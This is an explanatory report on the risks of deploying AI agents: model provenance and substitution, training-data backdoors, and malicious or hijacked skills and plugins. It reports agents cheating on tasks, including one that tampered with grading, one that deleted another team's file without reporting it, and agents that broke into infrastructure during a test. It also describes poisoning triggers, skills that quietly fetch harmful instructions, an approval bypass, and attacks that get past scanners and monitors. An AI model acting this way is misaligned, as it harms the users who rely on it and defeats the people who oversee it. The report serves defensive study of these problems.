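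Users of a hosted model can also lose access to it. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and every customer lost access to both. A day later Zhipu promoted GLM-5.2 with the argument that nobody should be able to revoke access to frontier AI at any moment. This was a sales pitch, but the point is sound. An authority that can withdraw a dangerous model can also stop the work of everyone who relies on it, whereas a company with the weights on its own server would have carried on processing invoices. That company would depend on its consultancy instead, though, and Vonk, who generally favours local models, still thinks that running one moves a user's dependence elsewhere rather than ending it.

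### Do deployers use these powers?

Some large companies clearly do test the models they use. Airbnb runs its own customised models, and the House committees reviewed internal evaluation records in their inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which suggests that at least one of the three had tested its models. These are technology companies with engineers available for such work. A firm of 200 people with no machine-learning staff gains little from being able to inspect a model unless it pays someone to do so.

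Deployers who rent an open model from a hosting company give up some of the oversight that open weights allow. They send their data to the hosting company, which also controls which version of the model they use. They can still download the same weights and test them separately, but many probably never do, since the main attraction of open models is their price. Good figures are lacking, and the committees found it hard even to track where American companies use Chinese models.

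### What a hosted provider still cannot see

Suppose the invoice company switches to a hosted model and keeps its harness, skills and mail-and-files server on its own machine. Each time the model runs, the provider receives the whole context and sees which tool calls the model requests, but not what the tools do on the company's server.

If the hobbyist's `extract.py` reads an invoice, copies the payroll folder to an outside address and then prints "£4,180", the provider receives only the £4,180. The provider also doesn't know which folders the script can open or whether a clerk approved a payment. If the model tries to email an invoice to an unfamiliar address, the provider can't easily tell whether the address belongs to the company's accountant or to a thief. Suspending the account would stop the model's next step, but it would not stop a script that was already running or cancel the passwords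 the company had given its servers.

The provider's protections may also depend on a harness that the customer doesn't use. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's own harness and standing instructions can reduce the propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, as quoted in EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026). A customer who connects a hosted model to a harness built by volunteers can't count on that reduction.

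EHO Musings concludes that whether a model's weights are open or closed reveals very little about a system's safety. That is too strong for malicious deployers, because a hosted provider may be the only outsider able to notice them. It is closer to the truth for an honest deployer. With either kind of model, the invoice company can record which files each script opens and where it sends data, and compare that with the model's requests. A hosted provider can't do this for the company.

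## Can a deployer tell which model its agent runs on?

On 19 March 2026 Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, and called it "frontier-level". The launch post gave prices and benchmark scores but did not name the model that Anysphere had started from, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) confirms. A developer who posts as Fynn found the name within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent Cursor's network traffic through a program that displays each request, and one request contained this identifier:

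`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a form of further training. Anysphere soon confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, replied that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Anysphere's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead gives the quarter as a share of pretraining, the long general phase of training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, admitted that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot had no complaint, and said that Anysphere had access to the model through an authorised partnership with the hosting company Fireworks.

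Cursor had around 50,000 business customers at the time. The discovery was lucky, because Anysphere had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it again for Composer 2. It could also have used a different identifier, as Fynn suggested ("At least rename the model ID").

### How a model's identity gets lost

A model's name is a label that people attach to a set of files. The weights contain no signature, and the text files that come with them are easy to edit.

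Suppose the invoice company's consultancy fine-tuned its model, then merged it with a stranger's derivative that was better at reading tables, by averaging the two models' weights. The consultancy then compressed the merged model to fit the company's server by storing each weight with less precision. Each step produced new files that match no published original, so the company can't identify them by comparing cryptographic hashes (short codes calculated from a file's contents). If the consultancy delivers the result under a name it chose itself, the company has to rely on the consultancy to say which models went into it.

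A customer of a hosted model doesn't even have the files. The customer names a model in each request, and the provider decides what to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that charges for the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, but runs the 70-billion-parameter one or a compressed copy to save money. A provider might also send some requests to a different version when the advertised one is busy, so two invoices processed in the same minute may go through different models.

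The first finding in a report on Chinese open-weight models by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee is that much of the models' use in the American economy is "hard to track". The committees contrast the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which inspectors could locate and remove. Companies can build a model into other products under a new name without having to disclose where it came from.

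Part of the reason, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) explains, is that downloading weights requires no commercial relationship with the developer, so there may be no contract or payment for an investigator to find. The committees' one broad figure is that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. But that site can't count the copies people make after downloading, and many downloads never end up in a product.

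Companies hold better records of the models they use. DoorDash could tell the committees how many Chinese model families it had deployed, at least above a certain computing cost. Its customers and suppliers have no such record. The committees recommend a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials, which would help only if every company in the supply chain reported its models honestly.

### How a provenance test works

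A deployer without records can still compare its model with likely base models. If it has the weights of both, it can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, whereas models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with very different weights. The invoice company could try this, because it has the consultancy's files and can download the candidate base models. A simple comparison can fail if someone has rearranged the weights, which is possible without changing the model's answers.

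Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that requires only the models' answers. The tester writes many short, random prompts with no obvious continuation, because almost any model would continue a prompt like "To be or not to" with "be". The tester then gives every prompt to the suspect model and its suspected base, and counts how often their first tokens match.

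Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester repeats the count with several control models that do similar work but that the suspect clearly wasn't derived from. The suspect counts as a derivative only if it agrees with the suspected base significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose the invoice company uses 1,000 prompts. Its model agrees with the suspected base on 300 of them, and with three controls on 240, 210 and 180. For each control, the company divides the gap between the two shares by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance. For the first control, with 0.27 as the average of the two shares, the result is:

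z = (0.30 − 0.24) / √(2 × 0.27 × 0.73 / 1,000) ≈ 3.02

If the suspect were really no closer to the base than to this control, a gap this large would turn up about 13 times in 10,000. Three comparisons give chance three opportunities to mislead, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sets a stricter limit for the smaller probabilities:

| Control | Prompts on which it agrees with the company's model | z | Probability of such a gap by chance | Limit |
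|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 3.02 | 0.0013 | 0.05 |
| B | 210 | 4.62 | 0.000002 | 0.025 |
| C | 180 | 6.28 | under 0.000001 | 0.017 |

All three probabilities are below their limits, so the company can conclude that its model probably descends from the suspected base. With the same shares but only 100 prompts, the probability for control A would be about 17%, and the test would be inconclusive. The company would also get a negative result if control A were an undisclosed derivative of the same base and agreed on, say, 310 prompts.

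### How often provenance tests are right

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of Hugging Face models, with more than 600 models in total. When they did not name a suspected parent, the test had to select from all the candidates. With 3,000 prompts per model, it found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. When they named one suspected parent in advance, as in the invoice example, almost all the positive results were correct.

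With more prompts, the test found more derivatives but also began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered far more than the number of prompts. With only four controls picked at random, the share of positive results that were correct fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which included specialised models for subjects such as medicine and programming. Two medical models can give similar answers because they do the same job, and comparing them with a general-purpose control won't reveal that.

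The largest models in these collections had 4 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Nikolić and colleagues also expect the test to miss copies that someone has since trained heavily. Robinson says Anysphere used about three times as much compute for its own training as went into the base model, so Composer 2 would probably have been hard to identify with this test.

The evaluation of the earlier provenance test did not include a supplier who tries to hide a model's origin, for instance by adding noise to its answers. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test, assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model or its interface to recognise the test's questions. These tests are therefore better suited to detecting careless suppliers than dishonest ones.

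*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a different test, which can work on text the suspect model has already produced, such as a social media account's posts. Later training examples partly overwrite the traces of earlier ones. If the text overlaps more with a known model's late training examples than with its early ones, that is evidence that the known model or a derivative produced it. The tester has to know the order of the training data, though, which a base model's developer will usually know and a deployer won't.

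### When a service swaps the model

Provenance tests check whether models are related, but a customer who pays for a particular hosted model wants to know whether that exact model is answering. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that unofficially resell access to well-known models. People use them because the official services are too expensive or unavailable in their country. The researchers found 17 shadow APIs in the code behind 187 academic papers and audited three of these services.

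They bought access to eight models from each of the three resellers. They used a fingerprinting program to send each model a set of questions and compare its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.8%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. The model that two of the resellers sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the program on services they had set up themselves, where they knew which model was running, and it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm, so the program's ordinary errors can't explain 11 flags. Not every mismatch looks like cost-cutting, since one reseller sold GPT-5 mini and apparently delivered the larger GPT-5. The mismatch rate can't be applied to established hosting companies, because individuals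 with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

Even a model that matched its fingerprint didn't always perform as expected. Gemini 2.5 Flash from all three resellers matched its fingerprint but answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% through Google's official service. The researchers could not establish why.

An ordinary benchmark can also fail to reveal a swap. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on a set of advanced science questions, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 44.6%. The gap was larger on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o mini scored 14.4%. A deployer that tests its agent only on routine work might not notice the swap until the agent faces a harder task.

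### Catching a provider that swaps some of the time

A provider that swaps the model for one request in ten is much harder to catch than one that swaps it for every request. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which change its output, so a test has to distinguish a substituted model from an unusual configuration.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a test from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, checks whether a provider is serving the advertised model by running a separate copy of that model. It uses the copy to calculate how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if the advertised model had written it. An unusual setting tends to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the test adjusts for the shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares that count with the counts from configurations known to serve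 the advertised model.

The researchers tried the test on 26 services they classed as honest, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. They then simulated a provider that replaced 10% of its answers with real ones from several substitute models. With 200 requests, the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. An audit of that size cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one processor.

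Two older tests, adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings, never detected a substitute model that answered 10% of requests in the conditions where the researchers compared them. One was a version of a test that had detected about 81% of swaps in Zhang and colleagues' own trial, where the substitute answered every request. A test that can detect a complete swap may therefore be useless for detecting an occasional one.

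*API-TAIL* also had a serious failure. When the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the test never caught a 10% swap, even with 400 requests. It caught a 25% swap only 7% of the time. The same older release was much easier to detect when another provider served it. This failure matters because close relatives are cheap and convenient substitutes.

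The test also requires the weights of the advertised model, which gives open-weight models an advantage. If the invoice company rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, it or an auditor can download the same weights and check the host. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model, because they have no independent copy to check the official service against. They can only compare a reseller's answers with those of the official service.

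Tests of this kind can't show which model the provider will run later. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses secure hardware that could prove which model handled a request, but providers would have to adopt it.

### Why identity matters

Models with similar abilities can behave very differently as agents. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting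 it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The developer's name alone is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Knowing whether a model is open isn't enough to tell either. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but that two closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, did worse still.

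These 25 scenarios can't predict how often an invoice agent would cheat, and further training could raise or lower the rate. But the models differ enough that a deployer who chose one for its good record and unknowingly got another could be running a much riskier agent.

Other differences appear only with certain inputs. The House committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, but a programmer who thought it was entirely Anysphere's work would have had little reason to check it for this problem.

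A model's identity also determines which warnings and rules apply. If researchers find a fault in a base model, deployers need to know whether their model derives from it. The committees want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work, and a contractor using Cursor on launch day could have broken such a rule without knowing it. Licences can impose duties too, and VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not at first have given the credit that Kimi K2.5's licence requires.

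### What a deployer still doesn't know

Anysphere has since published a paper on how it trained Composer 2, and it built the next version, Composer 2.5, on the same base model, Kimi K2.5. Customers now know the base model of both versions, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data for Composer 2.5's additional pretraining and fine-tuning as undisclosed. The invoice company is in a similar position if it identifies its base model but has never seen the consultancy's training data.

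That data could give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by adding "poisoned" examples to the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a large amount of clean data can strengthen the poison's effect, though most people would expect it to dilute it.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a copy of the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. This gave them 5,000 poisoned examples, none of which contained a word of German. A fresh copy trained only on these examples never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that an ordinary copy had written for users with other names or no name. The model trained on this mixture answered in German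 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

The researchers trained a model on the poisoned examples alone for just as many steps, and it still gave no German answers, so longer training doesn't explain the result. They suggest that with only poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, and the model tends to connect German with the task. The clean examples contain the same task without Michael, so the model connects German with the name instead.

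The number lists work only if the model trained on them has the same starting point as the model that wrote them. However, the researchers got a similar result with bird names from an 1838 book. Training Qwen3-8B on 600 examples that gave obsolete bird names to a user called Michael rarely made it answer general questions like someone from the 19th century. After they added 20,000 examples that gave names still in use to other users, it did so in 71.9% of its answers to Michael.

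A third experiment is closer to the cheating that Gray Swan measures. In the poisoned examples, an assistant was told that its only goal was to pass the grading, and it gamed the way its work was graded. Under that same instruction, a model trained on 20% poisoned and 80% clean data gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% when all the data was poisoned. Under a normal instruction, the model trained on the mixed data behaved about as well as before training.

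These are small models, and the researchers chose the mixtures to study the effect. Even so, the effect exposes a weakness in checking a dataset by training a trial model on it. Suppose the consultancy buys 5,000 labelled invoices, trains a trial model on them and finds nothing wrong. It then mixes them with its own 100,000 invoices and trains the real model, where the effect could still appear. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones in task and format, as two sets of invoices would. The consultancy should therefore test the final model, even if it has already checked each dataset separately.

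Testing the final model can still miss a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues knew to write "Michael" because they had chosen it as the trigger. Their results show how strongly the backdoor responds to the name, but not how often a tester who didn't know the name would find the backdoor. Thousands of prompts without the name would have revealed no German. Finding a backdoor through ordinary use therefore depends on guessing the trigger, and a clean result is weak evidence that none exists.

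In the invoice agent, the trigger for a backdoor could be a supplier's name. If the company tested the model on invoices from every supplier in its ledger, including some with changed bank details, it would catch a backdoor tied to one of those names, provided the bad behaviour showed up in the test. It would miss a backdoor tied to a supplier that an attacker plans to register next month, because that name isn't in the ledger yet.

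## Can a deployer tell what a skill or tool will do?

A skill should be easier to judge than a model. Nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's billions of weights, but the invoice company can open the hobbyist's skill folder and read every line of SKILL.md and `extract.py`. It can probably also read the code of the mail-and-files server, which runs on the company's own machine. It can't read the accounting server's code, which is on the vendor's computers.

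People install most skills without any review, according to The Hacker News (2026). Even careful reading wouldn't always help, because an agent's later behavior can depend on a web page, an update or another skill that nobody had seen when the company approved the first skill.

### What one approval covers

A clerk who installs the invoice-extraction skill with one click accepts its instructions, its script and its notes on invoice layouts, along with any software the script downloads and any website it contacts. Red Hat (2026), a software company, describes the same problem in plugins for Claude Code. A skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script reaches an MCP server, but the user only "consented to an install" and never agreed to the individual steps.

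On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Anysphere and Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format that bundles skills with the settings for MCP servers (*Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, 2026). One install can therefore add several skills and servers.

A harness can ask for approval again before each action, but this may not help much. If the clerk sees "Run `python scripts/extract.py invoice.pdf`?", the sensible answer is yes, but the prompt doesn't show what the script does. The approval step can also fail. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security vendor Wiz found a flaw that bypassed approval in all six assistants. The flaw involved symlinks, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere.

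### Harmful instructions that look ordinary

After reports of malicious skills on ClawHub in February 2026, the marketplace began screening skills with ClawScan and with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Palo Alto Networks sells products against this kind of attack, but Unit 42 gave details of the skills, and OpenClaw, the project behind ClawHub, deleted all five and banned the accounts involved.

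Three of the skills led to programs that steal data from Macs. Two were disguised as assistants for stock traders and would not work until the agent followed setup instructions on an outside page. The third had 22 megabytes of filler in one file, which can get it past scanners that skip very large files. Another security firm, JFrog, had publicly identified the third skill in March, but in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and anyone could download it.

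The other two skills are harder for a scanner to catch because the harm was in their plain instructions. One, money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges. It instructed the agent always to use its referral links, which earned money for the publisher. Recommending a bank and adding a link is not technically unusual for an agent, and the user would mistake the result for impartial advice. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's digital wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and sell to the public once the agents' activity had made the token look popular.

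Unit 42 found five harmful skills, but we can't tell from that count how many got through. VirusTotal's later *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of a much larger set of 35,878 skills. As its title indicates, some skill authors deliberately hide from reviewers what the agent will see.

### Instructions that the agent fetches later

In June 2026 the security firm AIR published an experiment with a skill that was clean when scanners checked it. The skill, brand-landingpage, was advertised as a way to build a web page for a business using Google's design tool Stitch. It contained no harmful code and no setup instructions of its own. Instead, it directed the agent to follow the documentation at a web address that AIR owned. At first, that address led to Google's real documentation.

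AIR then made the skill look popular by submitting it to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects to show approval. The collection accepted the skill after a few days, so anyone who looked it up there saw the collection's stars. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Once many people had installed it, AIR replaced the documentation with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

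Every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those built into Skills.sh. They were designed to examine the skill's folder, but the harmful part was on a website.

A human reviewer would probably have missed it too. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked AIR's account against GitHub's records and points out that an honest author could have written the same file. It told the agent to consult the latest documentation, install what was missing and not bother the user with technicalities, all of which are normal instructions for new software. Only the address was wrong, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to know the real address for Google's Stitch. The file was still on GitHub in late September, three months after AIR had revealed its purpose.

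AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. In a later post, *Plugin4Shell*, AIR says it "seized control of over 26,000 agents". That claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because the script only collected an address. How much more the script could have done depended on each agent's permissions.

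There is much stronger evidence for the method than for the number. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security firm Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on Skills.sh. It concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, but an attacker can keep changing the package until it passes. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside content, because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

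Money-radar used the same weakness for profit. Each time someone used the skill, the agent first downloaded a list of about 60 financial products from the publisher's server. The publisher could edit that list to change what every installed copy recommended. Even a user who had read the whole skill couldn't have known which bank it would favour the following week.

### Extensions that change after approval

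MCP allows a server's list of tools to change after approval, so a publisher who can change the extension doesn't need an outside page to give the agent new instructions. Suppose the developer of the mail-and-files server edits the email tool's description to instruct the agent to copy each message to an "archive" address. The agent reads the new instruction the next time it loads the list. The clerk has installed nothing new, so nobody at the company has a reason to check the description unless the harness compares the new list with the approved one.

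The code on a remote server can change while the tool descriptions stay the same. If the accounting vendor's supplier lookup started recording every query, the company would still see the same tool giving the same answers.

Attackers have already changed skills in this way. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, found cloned skills to which attackers had later added credential-stealing code. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. One user can download a skill many times, and some downloads may predate the malicious code, so this isn't the number of victims.

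According to Badhe and colleagues, late changes to a skill work so well for attackers because deployers trust an update on the strength of earlier versions. The download count and good reviews stay on the page, and the deployer remembers having checked the skill once. The researchers also consider an attacker who steals a trusted publisher's login, so the update comes from the account the deployer expects.

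### Repositories that change hands

Skills.sh only indexes skills, so each installation downloads the files from the author's GitHub repository. SkillsDirectory's command-line tool works the same way. If an author renames their GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. But a stranger may be able to claim the old name, and the marketplace's link would then lead to the stranger's files. GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories that pass a certain number of downloads, but this doesn't protect less popular ones.

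Holzbauer and colleagues looked for skills exposed in this way. For each candidate, they registered the abandoned account name and checked whether GitHub would let them recreate the repository, but did not recreate it. They found seven abandoned repositories that someone could have taken over, with 121 skills between them. The researchers have kept the account names so that nobody else can use them.

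The exposed skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. The study found only 121 exposed skills among 238,180, but that is a minimum, because nobody can register GitHub accounts automatically and the researchers checked only repositories with at least five stars. They reported the problem to the marketplaces and advised them to distribute the skills themselves, as ClawHub does.

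AIR gives far larger figures for what it calls SkillJacking, saying that repository takeovers hijacked 925 skills already in use and affected 134,000 agents. The two results don't contradict each other, because Holzbauer and colleagues counted skills that an attacker could take over, whereas AIR describes skills as already hijacked. But the smaller figure is safer to rely on, because Holzbauer and colleagues are university researchers who published their method, while AIR sells a product that protects against the problem.

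An attacker can also get into a repository that its owner never abandoned. *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, covers a campaign that AIR disclosed in November and named TrojanPony. The attackers hid malware in imitations of popular coding skills, stole developers' credentials and used them to infect more projects. AIR counted 487 affected repositories. Of these, 20 belonged to legitimate developers whose accounts or projects the attackers had broken into, so vetting those developers would not have protected a deployer.

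IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) explains that the imitations still did what the original skills did, so users had little reason to suspect anything. One was still on Skills.sh on 26 November and had passed three scans. Checking that a skill works is therefore a poor test of whether it is safe.

### A version lock that nobody checked

The usual answer to these changes is pinning. A reviewer approves one version of an extension, the marketplace records that version's hash, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in this step, called Plugin4Shell, in four widely used coding agents.

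*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes agents that requested the approved version of a plugin from its repository but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the repository could send different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin on a user's machine without the user doing anything. The fix is one line of code that compares the version received with the version the marketplace approved.

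AIR built working demonstrations in May and reported the flaw in June, according to Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*. The four developers had responded differently by the time AIR published:

| Agent | Developer | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | No fix released |
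| Gemini CLI | Google | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR's headline claim of millions of affected agents calls for more caution, because an attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin that people had installed. According to AIR, the attack on three of the four agents also required a kind of name that GitHub doesn't accept, so plugins hosted on GitHub weren't vulnerable to that version. AIR responds that the agents also officially support other hosts, and that the Gemini CLI variant didn't have this limit. AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace were safe.

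The flaw affected even careful deployers. An organisation that reviewed each plugin and pinned the reviewed version had done everything the system required, but could still have run code that nobody had reviewed. A marketplace couldn't fully solve the problem, because the missing check belonged in the agent. The invoice company, whose harness comes from volunteers, would have to find out whether that harness performs that check.

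### How often agents go along with a harmful skill

A harmful skill in the folder does nothing until the agent picks it and follows it. Badhe and colleagues tested the first step with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model received a task along with the names, descriptions and requested permissions of the five best-matching skills, and chose one. It couldn't see the skills' full instructions, and agents that load skills in stages usually can't either at this point. The researchers counted how often it chose a malicious skill that had made it into the five:

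| How the malicious skill was presented | How often the model chose it |
|---|---|
| With invented ratings, badges or endorsements | 45.6% |
| With false claims, such as being faster or working only on the user's machine | 27.3% |
| With its permissions understated | 11.4% |
| With a description copied from a harmless skill | 9.9% |
| With a direct command to choose it | 4.7% |

Picking one of five skills at random would select each one 20% of the time. Invented endorsements more than doubled that rate for the skill they promoted, while a blunt command seems to have made the model less likely to choose the skill. The model has evidently learned to resist crude manipulation, but it is open to the kind of false advertising that also works on people. The researchers tested only one model, a closed one, so the result may not apply to the invoice company's model.

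Evidence on the second step comes from *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, an August 2026 experiment summarised in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*. The researchers wrote 2,826 harmful skill files covering 11 types of attacker goal from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods. The attacks succeeded 95.5% to 96.1% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% on Qwen Code, a coding agent from the maker of the open-weight Qwen models.

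The experiment doesn't show that open-weight models are safer here. It compares two agents, each a combination of a harness and a model, and either part could explain the gap. A lower rate could also reflect failed attempts rather than caution. Small models often fail to follow useful skills correctly, and a model that skips steps in a good skill will presumably skip steps in a bad one. To settle the question, researchers would have to run open-weight and closed models in the same harness, as Li and colleagues did with helpful skills, and separate refusals from failed attempts.

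Even the lower figure is high enough that a deployer shouldn't count on the model to refuse a harmful skill. Apart from poor training, one reason models comply is that agents are supposed to follow their skills. According to The Hacker News, an agent gives a skill roughly the same authority as a user's request. A deployer may want a skill to send a file to an outside address, and the model often has no way to check.

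### Harmless alone, harmful together

Two extensions can also do harm together that neither would do alone, even if both developers are honest.

Suppose the accountancy firm's tax-check skill saves its notes in the supplier's shared folder so that an auditor can find them later, and the supplier-query skill attaches everything in that folder to its emails so that the supplier has all the paperwork. A reviewer could read each skill separately and find nothing wrong, because the first never sends anything and the second, used without the first, sends suppliers only their own invoices and orders. With both installed, Harrow Paper receives the company's private notes on its tax status, including any suspicion that it has been charging the wrong rate.

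An attacker can create such a combination deliberately by dividing the harmful behaviour between skills that look harmless. The paper *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* describes 213 cases in which the harm appeared only when the skills ran together, according to an AI-written digest, SnipVote's *Skill cascading attacks evade agent scanners across 213 test cases* (2026). The attacks got past scanners that check one skill at a time and monitors that watch the agent while it works, on systems including OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex.

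Badhe and colleagues tested simpler chains, in which one tool reads a confidential file, another summarises it and a third emails the summary. With nothing to stop them, all 50 chains reached the last step. This doesn't show how often a real model would build such a chain, because the researchers used a scripted harness that always carried out the steps. More usefully, they also tested a monitor that marked confidential text and followed it from tool to tool. It blocked those 50 chains but failed in all 50 cases where the model itself reworded the text before sending it, because the mark was attached to the original wording. This is a large gap, since rewording text is most of what a language model does.

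Checking combinations also takes much more work than checking extensions one by one. The invoice agent has two servers and three skills, which makes five extensions but ten pairs, not counting groups of three or the order in which the agent uses them. An agent with 50 extensions has 1,225 pairs. If the invoice company installs a sixth extension, it has five new pairs to check, and any later update to one of the six could mean rechecking five pairs.

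## How common are harmful skills?

Published estimates of the share of harmful skills range from well under 1% to almost half, mainly because researchers count different things. Some count only skills written to do harm, while others include careless code or anything a scanner labels suspicious. The estimates also depend on when researchers collect their data, because one attacker can flood a new marketplace with harmful skills within days.

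If the invoice company had picked its three skills at random from ClawHub at the start of February 2026, it would have had about a 32% chance of getting at least one malicious one. At the rate researchers confirmed on two other marketplaces in January, the chance would have been about 0.5%.

### Careless skills and malicious skills

In December 2025 Liu and colleagues collected skills from the marketplaces skills.rest and skillsmp.com. After removing duplicates, very short files and non-English skills, they had 31,132 left. Their program, which combines code rules with language-model classifiers, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of these.

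Liu and colleagues used "vulnerability" for deliberate malware, careless code and merely risky patterns, because their program couldn't reliably tell these apart. For example, a skill counted as vulnerable if it relied on other software without specifying an exact version. Only 5.2% of skills had a high-severity pattern, such as hidden instructions or code that collects passwords. They consider these patterns strong signs of malice, but they assigned the severity ratings in advance and did not check what each skill did.

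Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, tested whether suspicious skills were actually malicious. They collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026 and picked out 4,287 as suspicious in a first pass. They ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Of the 762 that showed a warning sign, two researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the 98,380. The marketplaces removed all 157.

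At the earlier study's rate of 5.2%, the snapshot would have contained about 5,100 such skills rather than 157. Most of that gap probably comes from requiring proof, but 157 is a minimum. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that passed the first check, and they stopped each run after 60 seconds, so they would have missed any harmful behavior that started later.

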